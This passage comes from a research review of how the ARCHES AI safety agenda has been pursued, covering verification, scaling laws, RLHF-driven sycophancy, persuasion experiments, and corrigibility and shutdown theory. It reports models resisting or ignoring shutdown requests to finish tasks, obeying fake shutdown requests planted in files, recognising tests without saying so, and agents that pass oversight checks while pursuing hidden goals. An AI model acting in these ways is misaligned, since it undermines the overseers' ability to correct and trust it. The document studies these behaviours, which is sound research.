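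All of these repairs need questions that have known answers and resemble the ones people will ask later. The prediction Critch and Krueger most wanted was a well-calibrated probability, before release, that a powerful system was aligned or at least not prepotent. They hoped a confidence-reporting method could provide it, but there is no such set of questions for this prediction, because developers cannot release a thousand potentially prepotent systems and count how many turn out badly.

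ARCHES allows for judging a forecaster who has no record. In its investment story, the buyer distrusts a second salesman, who has never made a prediction before, because he has done almost no research. Bad reasons can discredit an estimate, but it is much harder to see how good reasons could show that a stated 99% chance of safety is not really 95%.

A developer could publish such a probability in a *system card*, the document that accompanies a new model, or in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Without a relevant record, readers would have to judge the probability by the evidence behind it, which they may not get to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty, although it is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not the probability that a model is safe. METR,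 a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Developers can build a track record on smaller predictions, such as how often a new model will break a given rule in testing. But Critch and Krueger warned that calibrated safety reports might be fundamentally harder to produce for a system that can plan how to deceive the assessment. To carry out such a plan, a system would need, among other things, to recognize tests without saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 has done this, though that is not evidence that it had such a plan. Direction 2 is *absorbed*, with good fit for everyday answers and poor fit for the decision to release a powerful system.

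### Direction 3: formal verification for machine learning systems

Critch and Krueger point out that no one would want to test by experiment whether an AI system will overthrow human society after it is deployed. Bridge engineers supplement tests with physics. They calculate how much load a bridge can bear, and the calculation shows which assumptions must hold for the bridge to stand. The goal of Direction 3 is to develop arguments of this kind about AI systems.

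Direction 3 requires proofs about the AI system itself. AI systems made great advances in 2026 at writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line, but those proofs are about mathematical objects. A flawless proof in number theory gives no assurance about how the system that wrote it will behave when managing a bank account. The same skill could help with Direction 3, but only after somebody has stated what theorem about the system needs proving.

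Such a theorem has a standard form for neural networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem as showing that, for every input $x$ in a permitted set, the output $f(x)$ has some desired property. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for the whole set, whereas a test covers a single input. The most studied property is *local robustness*, which requires a classifier to keep giving the correct label if no pixel of a picture changes by more than a small amount.

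The search takes a lot of computation. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. If we fix which units output zero, the network becomes a simple linear function, but 30 units already allow more than a billion combinations. Verifiers can avoid checking them all, and an annual competition compares their progress. Still, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes every existing verifier as practical only for networks far smaller than a modern foundation model. The paper gets around this limit by attaching a small module to a large model and verifying only the module. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to Direction 1, using it to find circuits with provable guarantees.

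Faster verifiers would not solve the more basic problem that people rarely know how to write down what they want proved. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) contrasts neural networks with ordinary programs, which have natural requirements, such as eventually stopping. It adds that if we could formally define what a network should do, we would probably not need the network. We can write some partial requirements, for example that a lending system must ignore an applicant's sex, but we do not yet have a formula for "does not lead to human extinction". Critch and Krueger expected that specifying safety for a whole society might require progress on modelling human thought and beliefs and on the theory of coordination.

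The "guaranteed safe AI" programme directly addresses this problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, calls for a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. For a controller in a chemical plant, the world model might be the physics of the tanks, and the specification might be a limit on pressure. For a general assistant with internet access, the world model would have to include people, and a proof would be only as reliable as that model. The programme fits Direction 3 better than robustness research does because it includes the specification as part of the work.

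ARCHES also warned against publishing every formal test, since developers might fix whatever the tests detect and overlook everything else. It recommended reserving some criteria for the final release decision. *FormalJudge* (2026), which uses formal methods to oversee AI agents and cites the 2024 paper, acknowledges that someone who understands the checks could deliberately design an agent that passes them while pursuing a hidden objective.

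Direction 3 is *absorbed*, though the fit has been poor so far. The field has grown from the kind of work ARCHES cited in 2020, but its firm results are limited to small networks and narrow properties.

### Direction 5: predictive models of bounded rationality

For Direction 5, Critch and Krueger wanted a theory that would derive upper and lower limits on a system's ability from its computing resources. A sound upper limit would be more valuable for safety, because a regulator could use it to identify systems too small to be prepotent. The best theory they could cite, a 2016 model of an idealised reasoner called a *logical inductor*, gave no upper limits and no useful estimate of how much computing a given task would need.

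The nearest thing in practice is *scaling laws*, which were found by experiment and relate the resources used in training to a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual form as $L(C) = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is computing power, $L$ is the part of the loss that training can remove, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from smaller models. If $\beta$ were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut this loss by about 11%.

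Risk depends on what a model can do, however, and that is harder to predict than its loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Performance on the others may jump suddenly, or get worse before it gets better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, a simple law that links computing power directly to benchmark scores. Both findings can be right, since a law may work well for a chosen set of benchmarks under one training method and fail elsewhere.

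Even an accurate law of this kind predicts typical performance rather than a limit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to what ARCHES called for, because it estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of computing power. But it notes that post-training can change performance substantially with no change in the computing power used for the first stage of training. Models trained with better methods may therefore exceed a limit inferred from today's models.

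*Time horizons* measure an AI agent's ability in a more intuitive unit, the time people need to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The agent's chance on individual tasks of that length can differ from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, yet on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

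Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The trend has held up better than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,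 although both are tenfold increases.

Time horizons have done less well as predictions. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too low because a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

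Horizons can also overstate what models do outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

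The larger mismatch with Direction 5 is that METR's trend relates ability to a model's release date rather than to computing power. Training methods and the tools that agents use also improved as computing power grew, and the trend does not separate these effects. Scaling laws do start from computing power, which is why Direction 5 counts as *absorbed*, with partial fit. They help a company estimate what its next model will probably be able to do. But a regulator who wants to exempt small systems from oversight needs to know what such a system could never do, and neither scaling laws nor time horizons are enough to establish that.

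## Instructing a single AI system: preference learning and models of human minds

The three directions for instruction all concern the mind of the person giving the instructions. They are hard to pursue separately because anything a person does results from their preferences, beliefs and way of thinking together.

### Direction 6: preference learning

A programmer can write a goal as a score for the system to maximise, but this often goes wrong. A cleaning robot that scores points for picking up dirt may keep spilling dirt to pick it up again. Critch and Krueger wanted systems to work out what people would prefer, including things nobody thinks to mention. For a very powerful system, those include the continued existence of human society.

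The obvious evidence about what people want is what they do. Critch and Krueger write this relationship as $B(p) = b$, where $p$ is a person's preferences, $b$ is the behaviour we observe, and $B$ is everything about the person that turns preferences into behaviour. To recover $p$ from $b$, we have to know something about $B$. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. An intern who assumes that the doctor's beliefs are correct has to conclude that the allergy has gone or that the doctor wants to harm the patient. An intern who allows for false beliefs will guess that the doctor doesn't know about the allergy, and ask.

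AI companies mostly use a simpler method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It usually goes like this:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses.
2. Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
3. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each response a score that accounts for the raters' choices.
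4. The first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. The third step commonly uses a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

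$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. If 73 raters out of 100 prefer the first response, its score must be about 1 point higher.

An idealised version of the fourth step multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model would agree 20% of the time and correct the user 80% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time, that response scores about 0.4 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model will agree 27% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, it will agree about 65% of the time, so a mild bias among the raters becomes the model's usual behaviour.

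RLHF solved part of the preference-learning problem that ARCHES described in 2020. Raters can recognise a good answer without anyone having to define one, and assistants trained this way pick up many expectations that no programmer wrote down. But the formula has no term for $B$. A rater may choose a response because she prefers it, because she believes something false, or because she had no time to check it, and the reward model treats all three as preference. It also merges the choices of many raters into one score, which is a problem for multi/single delegation.

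### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward it. A rater may find the agreeing response more supportive, even though she knows it is wrong, or she may share the user's misconception and choose the response she thinks is true. The recorded choice is the same whether she expressed a preference or made a mistake.

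Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more responses made the selected response more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Optimisation therefore exaggerates the reward model's existing bias, which favoured correction on most of these prompts.

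The raters may be less biased than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the responses in three collections of human comparisons by how strongly they validated the user. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The gap evidently depends a lot on how developers recruit and instruct raters.

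Not all sycophancy comes from human ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, taken from successive stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these early models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. In one family of models, giving in to objections was worst after fine-tuning on example responses, and training on preferences then reduced it.

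In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI believes that the ratings signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

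More careful rating would not necessarily help, because people can sincerely prefer an answer that is bad for them. A thumbs-up records what someone liked at the time, and they might change their mind after seeing the consequences. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system. Those who got a sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Yet across the experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic systems more and were more inclined to use them again.

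ARCHES similarly warns that a system could satisfy people's short-term preferences to gain their trust and exploit it in ways they would later regret. Critch and Krueger pictured this as part of a longer-term strategy, but these experiments don't require the model to have one.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that would stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy. The correction is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. To apply it, developers need to detect what the user believes and know that it is false, so the correction depends on some of the belief inference that RLHF left out. Direction 6 is *absorbed*, with partial fit.

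### Direction 7: human belief inference

Critch and Krueger suggested modelling a person as solving a planning problem with incomplete information, and working backwards from her actions to what she believes and wants. They cited a test of this idea with 12 participants. Much of the later work is instead about whether language models have a *theory of mind*, the ability to recognise that other people's beliefs can differ from the facts. In the classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

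*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the approach to AI safety, giving models short stories, each with a multiple-choice question. Results in this field have been contradictory. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites one paper that reports that language models perform as well as adults on higher-order problems, such as what Ann thinks Bob believes, and another in which trivial changes to the stories make models fail. A third argues that the benchmarks are broken. Newer tests, such as *OmniToM* (2026), use explicit models of who believes what.

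Even a reliable pass would cover only part of Direction 7, because it would show only that a model can work out that the doctor doesn't know about the allergy. Critch and Krueger wanted systems to use such inferences when learning preferences, deferring to people and helping to settle disagreements. The experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that a model can be able to make an inference and still not use it. Their models had already chosen the correct answer, which is most of what they needed to infer that the user was mistaken, but they often adopted the user's answer.

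Telling a model more about the user can make this worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. An assistant could use a profile to explain a mistake in terms the user would accept, but these models went along with the mistake more often when they had one.

ARCHES listed the absorption of humanity's written knowledge as a side effect here because it would remove a barrier to prepotence. This has largely happened without any special method for inferring beliefs, since language models acquired much of that knowledge by learning to predict the next word. Direction 7 is *absorbed*, with poor fit.

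### Direction 8: human cognitive models

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, the most direct attempt at a general model of human behaviour. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. To predict each choice, they trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number. For the main test, they held back the data from 10% of the participants.

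Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices those people made, compared with about 56% for the original Llama and about 57% for specialised psychological models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on some tasks absent from its training, including a gambling game with three options when it had seen similar games with two.

Researchers dispute whether Centaur counts as a model of *cognition*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. When other researchers removed crucial task information from the prompts in four experiments, Centaur still generally outperformed the specialised models. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in people's earlier choices, which it can follow without modelling what those people were trying to do.

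This objection is serious for preference learning. Critch and Krueger hoped that separate accounts of memory, attention and planning would make it possible to solve $B(p) = b$ for $p$. Centaur predicts $b$. It can predict that someone will pick the worse of two bets, but we can't tell from the prediction whether they misjudged the odds or enjoy the risk.

The training that makes language models useful assistants also makes them slightly worse at predicting people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Base models predicted these responses better than the versions trained to follow instructions, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. This small effect has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models have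 improved. Post-training need not have this effect, since Centaur's additional training improved its predictions on new tasks. But assistants are trained to give correct answers, and a model of human thought also has to reproduce people's errors.

Binz and colleagues also gave the models personal details such as age, nationality and clinical diagnosis, but these hardly helped them predict what an individual would do. Past behaviour may be a better guide. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict a person's choices in one experiment from their choices in another. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, which combines predicting individual behaviour with psychological measurement and draws on data that include personal writing. Direction 8 is *absorbed*, with good fit for predicting behaviour but poor fit for explaining it.

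### Persuasion and the warning about manipulation

Critch and Krueger warned that a sufficiently detailed model of a person could be used to work out what to show or tell that person to convince them of something. In the extreme case, a system might become prepotent by manipulating all of human society.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested persuasion in conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each model tried to move the participant towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. In a follow-up with one model, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

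Personal information made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. The result counts against the idea that AI persuasion works mainly by tailoring arguments to individuals, and it fits the finding that personal details barely help models predict what individuals will do.

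Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method closer to what Critch and Krueger feared. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for the open models they tested, and raised a small one from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. For commercial models the gain averaged only 0.6 points. The method needed only a general prediction of how people respond, not a profile of the individual. Like RLHF, it uses a reward model, but one that predicts change of opinion instead of the rater's approval.

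The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is worrying, but it does not prove deliberate deception. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can also influence political behaviour, with sizeable effects in experiments that included petitions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan actions that lead someone to form a particular belief, which is closer to deception as ARCHES describes it.

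All of this is far from control over a society. In the British experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a single conversation and instructed the models to persuade them. Outside a study, people can end the conversation, and they hear opposing arguments from rivals. The experiments do support the weaker warning that predictive models of people can be used to persuade them, and they suggest that models of people in general may be enough to do so.

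### A popular direction with little debt to ARCHES

Companies now use preference learning to build nearly every major AI assistant, but there is little reason to think ARCHES caused this. The formula for comparisons is decades older, and ARCHES discusses a 2018 agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues for using learned rewards to align AI systems. Critch and Krueger described preference learning as an active field with commercial uses, and expected personal assistants to bring more such uses within the decade.

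These commercial uses help explain why the problem of handling people's mistakes and false beliefs remained unsolved. Critch and Krueger wrote that, to add anything to existential safety, work on preference learning might need to concentrate on methods that would scale to far more advanced systems and avoid mistaking errors of judgement for preferences. Customers reward the company that first offers an assistant that follows instructions well, but Cheng and colleagues point out that they may also reward sycophancy. Researchers motivated by ARCHES could have contributed most on mistakes and false beliefs. Critch later gave preference learning a low rating for its value to existential safety.

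For Direction 8, any influence is more likely to have run from cognitive science to ARCHES than the reverse. ARCHES repeatedly cites the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, who later co-wrote both the Centaur paper and its 2026 successor. The 2026 paper proposes using accurate models of people to train psychiatrists, design lessons and anticipate how the public will respond to a policy.

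## Keeping control of a single AI system: shutdown, handoff, corrigibility and deference

ARCHES has three directions for stopping a single AI system or taking over from it, and they are easy to confuse. (The fourth direction under control, Direction 12, is about game theory.)

Direction 9 (generalizable shutdown and handoff methods) is about the state a system leaves behind when it stops. Critch and Krueger suggest calling a shutdown safe if a human controller can proceed safely from that state. Direction 10 (corrigibility) is about whether the system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Direction 11 (deference to humans) is about who makes the decision when the system thinks it knows better than the humans.

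An autopilot can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the captain presses the off button in a steep turn and the autopilot disengages immediately. The autopilot is corrigible, but the handoff is bad. In a good handoff, it would level the aircraft, report any faulty sensor and keep flying until she had taken the controls. It would also be deferential if it let her choose the airport even when it had calculated that a different one was safer.

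Critch and Krueger warn about deference using the example of an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid. If the system lets a single person decide to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. The system would be corrigible and deferential, but perhaps to the wrong person. Obedience would be much less dangerous if a shutdown procedure handed the grid over to a staffed control room while keeping the power on.

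In Critch and Krueger's medical example, Dr Betty is sure that her patient Allan needs an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires his consent, and she expects him to refuse. Deference means she has to ask anyway. If she slipped the drug in with his other medicines but stopped when he noticed and objected, she would be corrigible but not deferential. Critch and Krueger think a system needs some deference to remain corrigible, because it should consult people before any decision that might make it impossible to correct.

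### Direction 9: generalizable shutdown and handoff methods

Almost every machine and program has its own shutdown procedure, but in 2020 Critch and Krueger found little technical work on general ones. Most of the research they cited was about robots passing objects to people, or cars and drones returning control to a human. One exception was Electric Elves, an assistant that scheduled meetings and ordered meals for a group of researchers in California for six months. It chose who should make each decision by weighing how good each party's choice was likely to be, how likely a person was to reply in time, and how harmful a delay would be. So a fairly general handoff method existed outside vehicles and robots long before ARCHES, although it transferred individual decisions rather than control of something already in motion.

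Some recent work on handoff studies the opposite transfer, from the person to the machine. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person and a machine that have access to different facts about a case. The person either acts or hands the decision over without reviewing the result. If travellers never let a program book their business trips, for example, its designer should stop optimising it for business trips and make it better at booking holidays. The best delegate can produce far better joint results than the machine that performs best alone, but finding it is computationally hard in general. The model applies to shopping as well as driving. It contributes little to Direction 9, however, because the person chooses before the machine starts and never has to take over a half-finished job. The paper also cites studies of machines that delegate to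 people, which are more relevant to Direction 9.

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly engineering students, to judge an AI system's answers to seven questions about videos. After judging each answer, participants said how they would use the system for a similar task. They said they would use it and check the output 59% of the time, and delegate fully 12% of the time. Because these were only intentions, the researchers propose that future studies record what people do after delegating, including how they recover control. Such records would be useful for Direction 9, but the researchers have not yet collected any.

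Leaving unfinished work in good order is the harder part of the problem. If someone stops an AI agent while it is moving a company's customer records to a new database, an employee can take over safely only by knowing which records have moved, which exist in both places, and whether customers can still log in. A general method would have to provide this kind of information for tasks its designers had never seen. The provisional verdict for Direction 9 is *absorbed*, with poor fit, because there are general methods for choosing who should decide, but they don't cover handing back a task under way.

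### The off-switch game

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI differs from ordinary machines because an AI system may model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. The system would not need to fear death to do this. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone. In their model, a robot can do one of three things:

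- act at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off

The robot's aim is to get the best result for the human, but it is unsure how much she would value the action.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which a program called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. The average is 10, so booking is better than doing nothing. Rob can also ask Alice first. There is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

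If $U$ is the value of the action to a human who always chooses correctly, the gain from asking is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0)$$

The gain from asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the human will stop the action if it is bad. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

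### When asking stops being worthwhile

Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice, and even a small error rate could erase the half-point gain from asking. If he confused yes and no 2% of the time, asking would be worth about 39.7, and he would do better to book without asking. The human can also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. When the human in their model can make errors, the robot's reason to wait depends on the balance between its own uncertainty and her unreliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

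A wrong prior (a mistaken set of starting beliefs) does more damage. Suppose Rob is programmed to be certain that the hotel is worth between 10 and 90 to Alice. Booking and asking are now both worth 50, so asking gains nothing, and any small drawback or risk of error in asking makes booking better. Even if Alice hates the hotel and refuses it, Rob can only conclude that she has made a mistake, because its beliefs rule out her hating it.

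*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already shown how harmful such errors can be. In its example, a system has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus. Half the time the error is harmless. In the other half (5% of all cases), the system takes an action that loses the human 50 points, because it calculates that the action is excellent whatever the human says. This lowers the expected result by 2.5 points, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so using the system has a negative expected value.

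Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to follow it. If programmers hard-code the system to obey, the expected result rises to 0.9, but it becomes negative again if the system can find a route that avoids the button. Carey concludes that people need a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the programmers having got the system's beliefs and goals right.

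Neth adds that a machine might not value information. The argument for asking assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. A cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Perfect revision also requires more computation than any realistic system could perform, and a sufficiently advanced system would probably know this about itself.

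### Other ways to make a system corrigible

Critch and Krueger suggested looking for mechanisms other than uncertainty about the goal, and several researchers have done so. One idea is to make the system indifferent to being switched off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that show why this is difficult. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else it values. If it expects to get more of what it values by staying on, it has a reason to prevent shutdown, and if it expects to get less, it has a reason to cause it. It leaves the button alone only when the two are exactly equal, and the slightest change makes them unequal.

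Thornley proposes giving agents *incomplete preferences*. A person choosing between careers as a nurse and a pianist may have no preference, and still have none after the hospital offers another £100 a year. This differs from valuing the two careers exactly equally, in which case the raise would make the person prefer nursing. Thornley wants agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good the longer one is. Thornley hopes such an agent would work well for as long as it was on and never give up anything to change when it was switched off.

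*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid and reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length of their lives and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In one example, an agent has two moves, or five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. The specially trained agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer life offered a thousand coins. Some of this loss is intended, because people may struggle to stop an agent that prolongs its life whenever that would be useful. But it is a drawback when a system's job requires it to stay on, such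 as monitoring patients overnight.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function makes an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down for a reward of zero, tamper with its reward signal to get more than twice the highest normal reward, or enter disastrous states that the signal mistakenly rewards. Nayebi avoids the problem by giving the agent five goals in strict order: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes the gap between weights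 infinite.

Nayebi's guarantees weaken as the agent's learned versions of the five goals become less accurate. Corrigibility helps only if the human presses the switch when she should, so a corrigible agent can do more harm than good if nobody is paying attention. If an attacker can rewrite the agent at will, no general procedure can determine whether the rewritten agent will ever resist correction, although auditors can check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

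*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a method that it claims avoids the loss of performance. The agent judges each action by the reward it would expect if it could block changes to its goals without losing any reward, so it gains nothing by actually blocking them. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models given the idea in their prompts. These results fall far short of showing that the behaviour would hold in a powerful system.

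Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility the system's only goal. The system would protect itself only as a tool its owner might need, and would stop doing so when told to shut down. They suggest that a nearly corrigible system might help its owner correct its remaining faults, so that small training errors would shrink over time. The paper is a research plan and has no results. The proposal also relies heavily on the owner giving good orders. In their examples, the system fails if it is told to throw away all the food in the pantry and gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, or if it refuses to write a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust. Potham and Harms therefore want certification and audits for owners, and technical limits on what they can order.

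Thorstad doubts that resistance to shutdown is as likely as much of this work assumes. A dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but may still drop it when told to. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep running but stop on request, particularly if it took the request as a warning of disaster. This is a fair objection to inferring catastrophe directly from Thornley's theorems. However, it assumes that the system has learned at least some respect for human wishes and understands the warning, whereas Carey's faulty system received the instruction and calculated that it should ignore it.

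### Shutdown tests and company rules

Current models usually stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished computing work and gave models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the overall rate of non-compliance was about 1% to 4%, depending on the type of work. No model complied every time. Some continued even after confirming that the request was genuine, and gave finishing the task as their reason.

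When the researchers removed the means of checking, most models complied less often. Some also stopped because of fake requests planted in files they were reading. A system that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, a side effect that Critch and Krueger did not list under corrigibility.

The tests provide little evidence about extreme cases. Thorstad makes this point about an earlier experiment, in which three of thirteen models usually avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their work on mathematics problems. Clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, and continuing would have done no serious harm. The tests by Biyani and colleagues also don't measure handoff, because an agent passes if it stops, whatever state it leaves the work in. Better handoff methods might improve compliance, since one reason models gave for continuing was that finished work had not yet been submitted.

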